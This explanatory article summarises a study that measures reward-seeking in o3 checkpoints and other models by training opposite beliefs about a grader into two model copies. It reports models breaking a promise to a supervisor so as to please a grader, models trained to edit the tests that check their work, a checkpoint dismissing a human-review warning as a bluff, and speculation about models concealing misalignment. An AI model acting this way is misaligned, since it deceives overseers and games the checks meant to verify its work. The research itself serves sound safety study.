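A capable model may also disbelieve a false reward in a prompt, or decide that it is being tested and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoid this problem by training beliefs about the grader into the model's weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is their full paper on the experiment that gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader.

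The researchers first write a description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions to loops. Another language model expands it into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. A second set of the same size gives the opposite preference to the rival authority, which is users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might simply imitate that behavior.

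In early experiments without a rival, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law preferred comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. With opposed preferences, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code shows feature $f$. In the first copy's documents the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the rival $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second copy's documents it is the other way round. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, however much it likes comprehensions.

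The researchers tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

The rise over o3's training appeared across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew against every rival. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but much less certain on some longer ones.

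In the honesty test, the model has to promise its supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs for the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

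Models that had learned to exploit their rewards showed a similar change. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests meant to check their work. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the second model had a weaker tendency to exploit its rewards. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than editing tests.

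Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about reward, while the bandit studies changed the rewards that agents received. A bandit agent follows a false reward partly because the reward is its evidence about the arms. The late o3 checkpoint received no false reward in the promise task, and its documents told it what OpenAI's leaders wanted, so it can't have sided with the grader merely because it lacked information about anyone else's wishes. Training of this kind normally gives the score only to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so a model can apparently become sensitive to reward without receiving it as an input.

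The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and training on the documents may have had side effects. After training on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before, probably because both sets mentioned honesty repeatedly. But a side effect shared by both copies wouldn't create a gap between them, and biases in the documents can't easily explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next, since both checkpoints were trained on the same documents.

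A simpler test suggests what the models were responding to. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, varies this set-up. The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one, including when the hint used the word "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any conspicuous text. It also sometimes followed the hint after a warning that a human would review its reasoning, in some cases after reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

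None of these tests shows whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that wanted it only as a means would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect anything it cared about, but in these experiments the grader always appears to matter. One commenter on the forum post argued that a model with long-term plans wouldn't act on such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose it. The post's author replied that nothing in the model's training so far had penalised looking misaligned. Such a model could also reasonably expect that getting caught on a toy task wouldn't lead to retraining that changed its goals.
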